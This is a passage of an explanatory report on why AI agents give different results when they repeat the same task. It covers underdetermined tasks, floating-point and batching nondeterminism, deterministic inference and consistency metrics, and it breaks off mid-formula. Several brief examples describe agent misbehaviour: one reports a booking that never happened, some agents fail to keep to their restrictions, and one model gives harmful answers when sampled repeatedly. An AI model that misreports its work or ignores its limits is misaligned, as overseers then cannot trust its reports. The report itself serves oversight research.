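# Run-to-run inconsistency of AI agents on underdetermined tasks, and its cost to oversight

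## What is an underdetermined task, and what counts as inconsistency?

Run-to-run inconsistency is the tendency of an AI agent to take different steps, deliver different work or reach a different conclusion when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Some of this variation is error, but many tasks have more than one good solution, and an agent that arrives at a different one each time may be right every time. Both kinds of variation make agents harder to oversee, because what people learn from watching one attempt may not hold for the next.

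### Agents, runs and temperature

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"). The model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The scaffold supplies the instructions, runs the commands that the model writes, such as a database query or a web search, and adds the results to the text the model continues from. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes agents as systems that pursue goals through tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, with much less human help than earlier systems needed. Testing an agent always means testing the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, points out, so an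 old model with a new scaffold is a different agent.

A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. Its trajectory is the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The trajectory can be misleading about the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end with a message saying the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Runs differ partly because the model draws its tokens at random. At each step it assigns a score z to every token v in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

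$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

The temperature, T, controls how random the draw of each token is. Suppose an agent is writing a database query, and at T = 1 the next token is "30" with probability 0.6 and "90" with probability 0.4. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches 0, the probability of "30" approaches 1. Such a draw hardly matters in a chatbot's small talk, but it can determine the rest of an agent's run, since every later step builds on the query's result.

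Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, although that setting should in principle make every run identical. Users of several recent models can't choose the temperature anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any non-default value, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

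### The acceptable set

Suppose a manager asks an agent with access to the company's order database to "report how many active customers we have", and nobody has told the agent what "active" means. Some analysts would count everyone who bought something in the last 30 days, and others everyone who did so in the last 90. Both answers would be reasonable, even if the first were 4,200 customers and the second 6,100.

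A task's acceptable set contains every solution that would satisfy the task as a competent judge reads it. For the manager's request, the set includes at least these two counts, ideally each with its rule stated. It excludes many other answers, such as the number of people who ever opened an account. A task is underdetermined when its acceptable set contains several solutions that differ in ways that matter. The manager's request is underdetermined because the two counts differ by 1,900 customers. It wouldn't be if the acceptable reports all gave the same count and differed only in font.

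The acceptable set can differ from the set of answers an automatic grader accepts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though by Anthropic's account its solution served the user better than the expected one. A similar fault turned up in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two domain experts should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a solution. An underdetermined task can meet that standard as long as the experts agree that 4,200 and 6,100 both pass.

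### Three explanations for the same disagreement

Suppose ten runs of the manager's request return 4,200 six times and 6,100 four times. At least three different situations could produce these results.

The task may really be underdetermined, as when the manager wants only a rough idea of the company's size and either count will do. In that case no run is wrong, but a manager who gets different numbers on Monday and Tuesday can still reasonably complain.

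Or the instruction may be underspecified, meaning that it omits something its author wants. For example, the manager might need the 90-day count because the board uses it, but forget to say so. Six runs would then have missed an intention they could not have inferred from the request. Ordinary office verbs can also leave the intention unclear. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when to hold back, includes instructions to "finalize" something, which may mean save it or send it, and to "reconcile" something, which may mean write a report or take procurement action. An agent that guesses wrong may do something irreversible.

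Or the task may have one right answer that is hard to get. Suppose the company does define "active" as 90 days, in a document the agent could have opened, and six runs never opened it. Those six runs are wrong. The request is worded exactly as before, but the context now settles what it means. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together fail to settle which actions the user intends, so the same words may be well specified in one office and underspecified in another.

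To work out which of these situations they are in, the manager's colleagues need to know what the manager wanted or what the document says. They can't work it out from ten more runs.

Published terms for these situations overlap. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates "semantic ambiguity", where a request has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, from "underspecification", where critical information is missing and nobody can solve the task without it. Yet one of its examples of missing information is "List top customers", where "top" could mean by revenue or by count. That example is very close to the manager's request, and it counts as unsolvable only if somebody has a particular answer in mind. Otherwise it is ambiguous.

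Pu and colleagues delete information from tasks that agents can already do, run agents several times on what remains, and check the results against the original task. They class the missing information as outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if the runs end differently and some succeed, and benign if all the runs reach the same success. Some deletions leave a clear but different request. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is cut to "Find me all users", every run may carry out the new request correctly and still fail by the original task's standard. They filter such cases out as new tasks.

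*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, with 20,160 runs on 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six vague or incomplete ones. It grades every version against the intended task. For example, one task originally asks for a line count, and a vaguer version asks for a suitable summary. An agent that responds to the vaguer version with a sensible summary of another kind would fail the check. This design works well for studying hidden intentions, but it can't tell us much about underdetermined tasks, because the standard stays the same even where the wording would allow other answers. The results do show that a finished product may reveal little about whether the agent followed its restrictions. When restrictions on the agent's actions were unclear or missing, agents completed the work only 2.1 percentage points less often, but their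 compliance with the restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

### Path, product and verdict

Runs can differ at three levels: the path (the steps taken), the product (the work delivered) and the verdict (the conclusion drawn). Two runs can match at one level and differ at another. For example, if the manager also asks whether the company should spend more on keeping its customers, a single agent might produce the following four runs.

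| Run | Path | Product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One database query with the 30-day rule; comparison with last quarter's 4,500 | 4,200 | Numbers are falling: spend more |
| B | Export of customer records to a spreadsheet; same rule and comparison as run A | 4,200 | Numbers are falling: spend more |
| C | One database query with the 90-day rule; comparison with last quarter's 5,800 | 6,100 | Numbers are rising: don't spend more |
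| D | One database query with the 30-day rule; comparison with 4,000 a year earlier | 4,200 | Numbers are rising: don't spend more |

Runs A and B take different paths to the same number and the same advice. Run C gives a different number from run A and the opposite advice. Run D gives the same number as run A but the opposite advice, so somebody who compared only the numbers would take it for a repeat of run A. Runs C and D give the same advice despite their different numbers. Checking whether runs match at one level therefore doesn't establish whether they match at another.

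How much each level matters depends on who is reviewing the work. The manager has no reason to care whether the agent worked as in run A or run B, but the company's privacy officer does, because run B leaves behind a spreadsheet of customer records.

The closest published counterpart to this division is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), which distinguishes "trajectory consistency" from "outcome consistency". Trajectory consistency concerns the path, meaning how often an agent uses each type of action across runs and in what order. Rabanser et al. note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing, but that this kind of consistency may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs agree in succeeding or failing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) illustrates inconsistent outcomes with an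 agent that gets through a maze on one attempt and fails the same maze on another.

The measure suits a maze, because an agent either gets out or doesn't, but it suits the manager's request poorly. A grader that accepts both definitions of "active" and any reasonable comparison would pass all four runs in the table, so the agent would have perfect outcome consistency even though it gave the manager contradictory advice.

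### Open tasks and random agents

Let x be the exact wording of a request together with its context, and let p(y | x) be the probability that an agent's run on x ends in solution y. The openness of a task depends on the size of its acceptable set, which contains every solution that would be good enough. Run-to-run inconsistency comes from the agent's randomness and is the spread of p(y | x) for a fixed x. The size of the acceptable set doesn't determine that spread, so an agent could give the same solution on every run even when many others would be acceptable.

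*Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions*, an undated online note, describes a thought experiment in which a language model with no randomness is given a vague instruction. The model would interpret the instruction the same way every time, but the user still couldn't have predicted that interpretation from the instruction. The note therefore advises that trying again may help if a bad result was due to chance, but that an instruction has to be rewritten if it permits a reading its author doesn't want.

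Agents that do draw at random can also be very consistent on open tasks. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models wrote ten programs for each of a set of underspecified exercises. All ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the benchmark. This effect is called semantic collapse. A manager who saw 4,200 ten times in a row would likewise have no hint that a 90-day rule existed.

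An agent can also give the same answer on every run and still be sensitive to wording. A fully deterministic agent might always answer 4,200 to "how many active customers do we have?" and 6,100 to "how many of our customers are active?", so repeating either question would show no variation. Rabanser and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a separate property, prompt robustness, and test it by rephrasing requests, for instance changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". In the notation above, rephrasing compares p(y | x) with p(y | x′), where x′ is the new wording. Real users rarely phrase a request the same way twice, so the inconsistency they see may come from run-to-run variation, sensitivity to wording, or both.

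### An older meaning of underspecification

Before agents became common, machine-learning researchers used "underspecification" to describe training rather than tasks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is true of both 3 and 7 and 6 and 4.

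To find out whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed for training. They then gave these models stress tests, inputs designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't reach. In every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with matching scores on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests, so a hospital couldn't have used the ordinary score to tell which of the models it was getting.

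That variation is between models and arises during training, so running the same model again on the same image won't reveal it. Somebody has to train a second model and compare the two. Run-to-run inconsistency is variation within a single trained model that receives the same request twice. In both cases, several solutions satisfy the stated criterion, whether that is a test score or the wording of a request, and something arbitrary determines which one results.

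### What overseers infer from the runs they see

The developers, customers and regulators who oversee agents rely on past runs for three things. They test an agent by giving it tasks and counting successes. They audit it by reading trajectories to find out what it did and why. They predict its behaviour to decide what to let it do unsupervised.

A test score is useful only if the runs in the test resemble the runs that customers will get, and a small number of runs may well not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested a small chat model on a set of harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

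A trajectory is evidence for an audit of what happened in that run, whatever happens in other runs, but auditors seldom want to know about only one run. If an auditor reads run A and reports that the agent counts customers without exporting their records, run B refutes that general claim about the agent.

Prediction extends the inference furthest beyond the evidence, because the situations of interest haven't occurred yet. Some safety assessments extend it even further by questioning the bare model and assuming that its answers indicate what an agent built on it will do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and finds it unsubstantiated, since a model inside a scaffold receives much longer and more complex inputs than a model answering a questionnaire. An overseer who watches the complete agent doesn't need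 that assumption, but still has to assume that the next run will resemble those already recorded.

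## Why do identical requests produce different runs, and can a run be repeated exactly?

Two runs of the same request can diverge for several reasons. The model samples its tokens at random, the hardware rounds its sums, the server processes other customers' requests at the same time, and the tools may return something new. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random sampling. Engineers who control the whole machine can remove most of the variation, but doing so slows the model down.

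### Random draws

At any temperature above 0, an agent makes thousands of random draws in a run. Suppose two runs have a 99.9% chance of picking the same token at each position. The chance that they match over 5,000 tokens is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

A formula generates the random numbers for the draws from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed yields the same series. An engineer can therefore keep a high temperature and still hope to get the same text twice, provided the server gives the request the same series each time. Servers handle many requests at once in numbered slots, and a request may change slots when others finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the random numbers to the request instead of the slot, so a request that moves continues its own series.

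Even then, the seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. In the query from the previous section, the next token is "30" with probability 0.6 and "90" otherwise. A random number of 0.5999 selects "30" if the probability of "30" is 0.6000, but "90" if it has fallen to 0.5998.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A model's probabilities shift slightly between runs because computers round numbers. Language models do their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits, so 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. In another of the essay's examples,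 eight numbers that sum to exactly zero give 102 different results when added in 10,000 random orders.

At temperature 0, a rounding difference can change which token the agent picks when two tokens have nearly the same score. Suppose the agent's arithmetic keeps three digits and the score for "30" is the sum of 10.0 and seven terms of 0.04. The score for "90" is 10.1 however the computer adds its terms.

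| How the computer adds the terms for "30" | Score for "30" | Score for "90" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, starting with 10.0: each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | "90" |
| In two halves: the first gives 10.0, the second gives 0.16, and together they make 10.16 | 10.2 | 10.1 | "30" |
| Exactly, with no rounding | 10.28 | 10.1 | "30" |

The runs in the first two rows use the same model, request and temperature, but one counts customers over 30 days and the other over 90.

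Real models add far more terms and usually keep more digits, but the same thing happens to them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. If the two small numbers come first, the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 1.0 and 0.0016 come first, the total is 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result. The paper also reports two temperature-0 answers to one question that diverged at a single word. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have". Such near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

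### Other people's requests

Yuan and colleagues say a computer can add the same numbers in a different order on each run because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads in parallel, and their order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it as incomplete. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same bits every time, even though the threads run in parallel. The routines (kernels) that a language model uses to produce text hardly ever let the order of addition depend on which thread finishes first.

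The size of the batch changes between runs. A server processes several customers' requests together to save time, and the way the kernels divide up their additions depends on how many requests there are. Zhao and colleagues describe the mechanism with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the GPU has processing units to spare, so it splits the sum between two of them and combines the halves. When four requests arrive together, each unit takes a whole sum and adds it from left to right. In the table above, the request would return "30" when alone and "90" when the server is busy. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same results, but the result looks random to a customer, who can't see the other requests.

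Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It got back 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

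In mixture-of-experts models, other requests can interfere more directly. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Because each expert has limited capacity, the choice of experts for one customer's token can depend on what other customers are processing at that moment (*DiFR*, 2025).

Other features of the hardware set-up besides batch size can also change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero. The accuracy of the two models that don't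 reason at length varied much less, with standard deviations below 2 points.

### Caches and compressed models

Caching is another source of variation for agents, though it barely matters for a single question and answer. At every step, the scaffold sends the model the whole transcript so far, so most of each request repeats the previous one. To save time, servers cache intermediate results for the repeated part. Reusing cached results and recomputing them can involve adding numbers in different orders, so an answer may depend on what the server had cached.

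*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect. The researchers gave agents 80 tool-using tasks at temperature 0, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, to rule out sampling and batching effects. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in all ten configurations, down to the probability of each of 277,280 tokens. The researchers then compared cached with uncached runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The runs differed on 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and on 82.5% when the model was compressed to four bits per weight (quantization).

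The extra divergence under compression comes mainly from the arithmetic. Going from 16-bit to three-bit weights increased how much the cache shifted the gap between the two leading tokens by a factor of 4.9. When the researchers ran the four-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels, the extra divergence became undetectable. Compression also makes the model's predictions less certain, which creates more near-ties, but only by a factor of about 1.2.

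A server's history can change an agent's runs. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, which stores whole conversations. With this cache off, repeating the 80 tasks changed 1 run; with it on, repeating them changed 31. Restoring the cache to the same state before each attempt made the results identical again. An agent's owner could therefore get a different run because of what someone else asked the server earlier, and neither the request nor the agent's settings would reveal the cause.

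Runs can differ without being worse overall. On a set of school mathematics problems, switching between the cached and uncached paths changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

### Tools and web pages that change

The causes described so far arise inside the model's server, but an agent also acts on a world that changes between runs. New orders arrive in the company's database, so even an agent that always counts the last 30 days will report a different number on Tuesday. That isn't inconsistency in the sense of the previous section, because the conditions have changed. It is less clear whether differences caused by timing count as inconsistency. If a slow network makes a database query run past its time limit, the agent may try a quicker query that defines "active" differently, and the manager will get 6,100 instead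 of 4,200.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, list timeouts, slow page loads and intermittent server errors among the reasons why the same web agent succeeds at a task once and fails it later. In their experiments, a plain agent could beat a more elaborate one in one run and lose to it in another. They repeated a task immediately whenever they could trace a failure to the network or the browser, so their published figures leave out some of the variation that a customer would see.

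Faults in the test setup can look like faults in the agent. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, has recalibrated limits on time, processor use and memory, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much repeated runs differ in practice in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, in which an agent has to repair the code and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one of their own and a fuller one, R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. In each scaffold, they ran the model at its developer's recommended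 temperature and at 0, for a total of twelve configurations. Ten runs of each configuration on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per trajectory.

Most published benchmark scores come from a single run per task. In this study, each configuration went through the benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks on its worst pass and 26.4% on its best. A developer who reported the best pass as an improvement over the worst would be claiming a five-point gain for an unchanged agent.

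Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between passes in any of the configurations. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way. The effect on scores is therefore worth checking before setting the temperature to 0 for repeatability.

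These totals understate how often outcomes on individual tasks changed, because a newly solved task cancels out a newly failed one. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that the median first token at which two trajectories differ fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, it was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. Temperature 0 thus delays the split by a sentence or two in a trajectory thousands of tokens long.

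An early difference in wording can be trivial, but in one case it may have affected whether the agent succeeded. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The file was the right one, but the agent inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second run searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, found the correct place and succeeded.

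Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the small difference in phrasing cascaded into opposite outcomes. The first tool calls do follow closely from the wording, but the link to success is weaker, since the run that searched one file could still have put the method in the right place. Testing that link would mean restarting many runs from each version of token 94 and comparing how often they succeed, because in a single pair a later accident could have made the difference.

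The study also doesn't separate variation caused by arithmetic from variation caused by the environment. It ran two of the models on local servers and the third through a commercial service. The variation appeared in both settings, so a fault in one installation is unlikely to explain it.

### Where runs begin to differ

An engineer who knows that runs diverge early still has to find out which part of the agent to change. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tried to do this for a working system that answers questions about a company's products. The agent decides what to search for in the documentation and how many searches to make, then writes an answer. The researchers asked it each of 739 questions ten times, with the same model, documents and settings.

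Each question had one page known to hold the answer. The agent retrieved that page in 61.5% of all runs. Over ten runs per question, it found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%. So for nearly a fifth of the questions, whether the agent found the page depended on the run.

Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in all. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing, and in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter, they did not. The researchers lined up the two trajectories in each of these pairs and recorded the first step where the agent acted differently.

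| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches: their number, type or content | 43.9% |
| Final text only, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single cause was a different number of searches in the opening round, which is where 20.1% of the differing pairs first diverged. For example, on a question about administrative and usage reporting in one product, one run made four searches at once, including one on audit logs, while another made three, all about reports. A developer could keep that number constant in the software, though Gupta and colleagues haven't tested whether this would make the answers agree.

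Their method attributes the divergence between two runs to the first difference it finds, so it tends to favor early steps. If two runs begin with slightly different searches, retrieve the same pages and then misread them in different ways, the method still attributes the divergence to the searches. The shares also depend on how dissimilar two searches must be to count as different, and the researchers tried only one threshold. In any case, differences in earlier steps don't explain every difference in the final text. In 185 pairs, the agent took the same steps and still made directly contradictory factual claims, which a reviewer who compared only the searches would have missed.

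Gupta and colleagues attribute most of this variation to sampling and note that some may come from the servers, but their study design can't separate the two.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposes fixing this with "batch-invariant" kernels, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are slower, though, because they always divide the work in the same way, even when another way would be faster for the current load. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

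In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of this idea for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later measured the slowdown under heavier use by running eleven requests on SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. For large models, Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74%.

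Both groups offer faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the usual fast way, then recompute them in blocks of a fixed shape before releasing them. Where the two versions differ, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need a correction, and the server skips the check for requests that don't have to be repeatable. Zhao and colleagues process each incoming prompt alone, then fill up the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size so that the fast kernels always divide the work in the same way. This raises output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels.

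As of late 2026, anyone who runs an open model can turn on some form of repeatability, but it is off by default in vLLM and SGLang, the two best-known serving programs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, whereas an earlier version of vLLM needed NVIDIA's H- or B-series chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes that program's mode as "fully deterministic", and the mode supports temperatures above 0 through seeds. Customers of a hosted model can't turn these modes on themselves and are limited to what the provider offers.

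How well do the switches work? To test them, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, first had to say what deterministic inference means. Take two requests on the same model and installation, with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator. Let ℓᵢ and yᵢ be the scores and the token that the first request gets at position i, and let ℓ′ᵢ and y′ᵢ be those of the second. If the server has so far produced n tokens for one and n′ for the other, their definition requires

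$$\ell_i = \ell'_i \quad \text{and} \quad y_i = y'_i \quad \text{for every } i \le \min(n, n')$$

bit for bit, no matter which other requests the server handles, how it cuts up the prompt or what its cache contains. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct. A server that returned the same nonsense every time would satisfy it.

vLLM's deterministic mode passed all of their tests on one model, Llama3.1-8B. SGLang's passed with one set of attention kernels, but with another it failed nearly all comparisons between scores computed while writing a text and scores computed by reading the finished text back. On a second model, Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both programs showed mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so a user would do well to consult it. A mismatch in the scores changes the text only if it tips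 a near-tie, but the experiments on caching suggest that over a long run an agent will meet some. Qin and colleagues built a server of their own, partly verified by mathematical proof, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode and slower than SGLang's.

None of these guarantees extends to a different machine. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version or number of GPUs from theirs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU, and proposes restricting the arithmetic to standardised operations that all types perform identically. Without such a restriction, a company that replaces its GPUs may be unable to repeat its earlier runs exactly.

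### Replay and re-run

Suppose the manager wants to know in March how the agent arrived at 4,200 customers in January. The manager can replay the run by stepping through the stored trajectory, or re-run it by giving the agent the task again.

A replay needs only a complete log. It doesn't need deterministic kernels, because the model generates nothing during a replay. *Same Request, Different Answer* comes with logs of its individual requests and a program that recalculates every figure in the paper from them, so a reader can check the researchers' calculations without a GPU. But only new runs could show whether the same tasks diverge again. Likewise, replaying January's trajectory can't show whether the agent would choose the 30-day rule again.

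A re-run does test the agent, but it is exact only if the model, scaffold, prompt, seed, kernels, hardware and tool responses are all the same as in the first run. The tool responses are the hardest to reproduce, because the order database will have changed between a first run in January and a re-run in March. Engineers can restore a copy of the January database, if somebody kept one, or they can run the model again and feed it the tool results from the log. The second method works only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before, because the log contains no reply to a new query.

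Exact re-runs can be used to check whether a run is genuine. *DiFR* explains that when the model, software and device are fixed and the kernels are deterministic, a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model can run the request once on the promised model and look for any difference. But providers use several types of GPU and their own kernels, so an honest provider's output may also differ.

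### A repeatable choice can still be an arbitrary one

If the engineers succeed and the re-run returns 4,200 again, identical down to the last bit, this does not confirm that 4,200 is the agent's settled answer, although the manager may well think it does.

Write f(x, s) for the solution that the agent delivers on request x with seed s, when everything else is fixed and deterministic. The distribution p(y | x) from the previous section is then a matter of counting seeds:

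$$p(y \mid x) = \text{the share of seeds } s \text{ for which } f(x, s) = y$$

Suppose 60% of seeds lead to 4,200 and 40% to 6,100. Repeating the task with seed 42, SGLang's default in deterministic mode, gives the same number every time, so a thousand repetitions provide no more information about the other seeds than one does. The agent's choice between the two definitions still depends on the seed, but fixing the seed hides this from the manager.

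Temperature 0 has the same problem, even though it leaves no seed to vary. In the earlier table, a batch-invariant kernel that always adds from left to right would return "90" on every run because of a rounding error, although the exact sum favours "30". After a change of GPU, the agent might count over 30 days just as consistently. The answers about Feynman are an example with real text. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of his birthplace are acceptable, but a reader couldn't tell from the deterministic server's 1,000 identical answers that the other version was ever close to being chosen.

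*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference altogether, claiming that the variation in a model's outputs is worth preserving.

Users can have both repeatability and spread, though *Stochastic CHAOS* presents them as a choice. According to SGLang's documentation, different seeds in its deterministic mode give different answers, and reusing a seed repeats its answer. The manager's colleagues could run the task with ten seeds, find six counts of 4,200 and four of 6,100, and then repeat any run exactly to see where the agent chose its definition of "active".

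## How is consistency measured, and how consistent are current agents?

Researchers measure consistency by running an agent several times on each of many tasks and comparing the runs. The simplest measures compare only whether the runs succeeded, while others compare what the agent did, what resources it used or what it delivered. Current agents score poorly even on the simplest measures. In a November 2026 test of office work, the best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times.

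### At least once, or every time

Let T be the number of tasks and pₜ the probability that a run on task t succeeds. If the runs are independent, these formulas give the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds and the chance that all k succeed, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

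Pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten versions of a script and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent handles the same refund request for many customers.

The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) recounts that in early τ-bench results, an agent with an average success rate of 60% might score only 25% when it had to succeed on all of several trials.

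Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The two agents would get equal scores on most published benchmarks. But the steady agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, while the erratic agent's owner can't, because it may fail any task next time. Statisticians would attribute the steady agent's errors to bias and the erratic agent's to variance.

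### Outcome consistency

The last row of the table uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University. They run each task K times and write p̂ₜ for the share of runs on task t that succeed:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in two. Here p̂ₜ is 0.6, so the task contributes 0.04.

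An agent that fails a task every time therefore counts as consistent on that task, and an agent that never solved anything would score a perfect 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard, reports that a missing software component once made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file. Those repeated failures would have raised its outcome consistency.

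The formula also treats all failures as the same. The tracker describes outcome consistency as whether the agent returns the same final response every time, but an agent that gave five different wrong answers to a question would get a perfect consistency score on that question.

With few runs, the score comes out too high on average. If the true chance of success is p, the expected contribution of a task is

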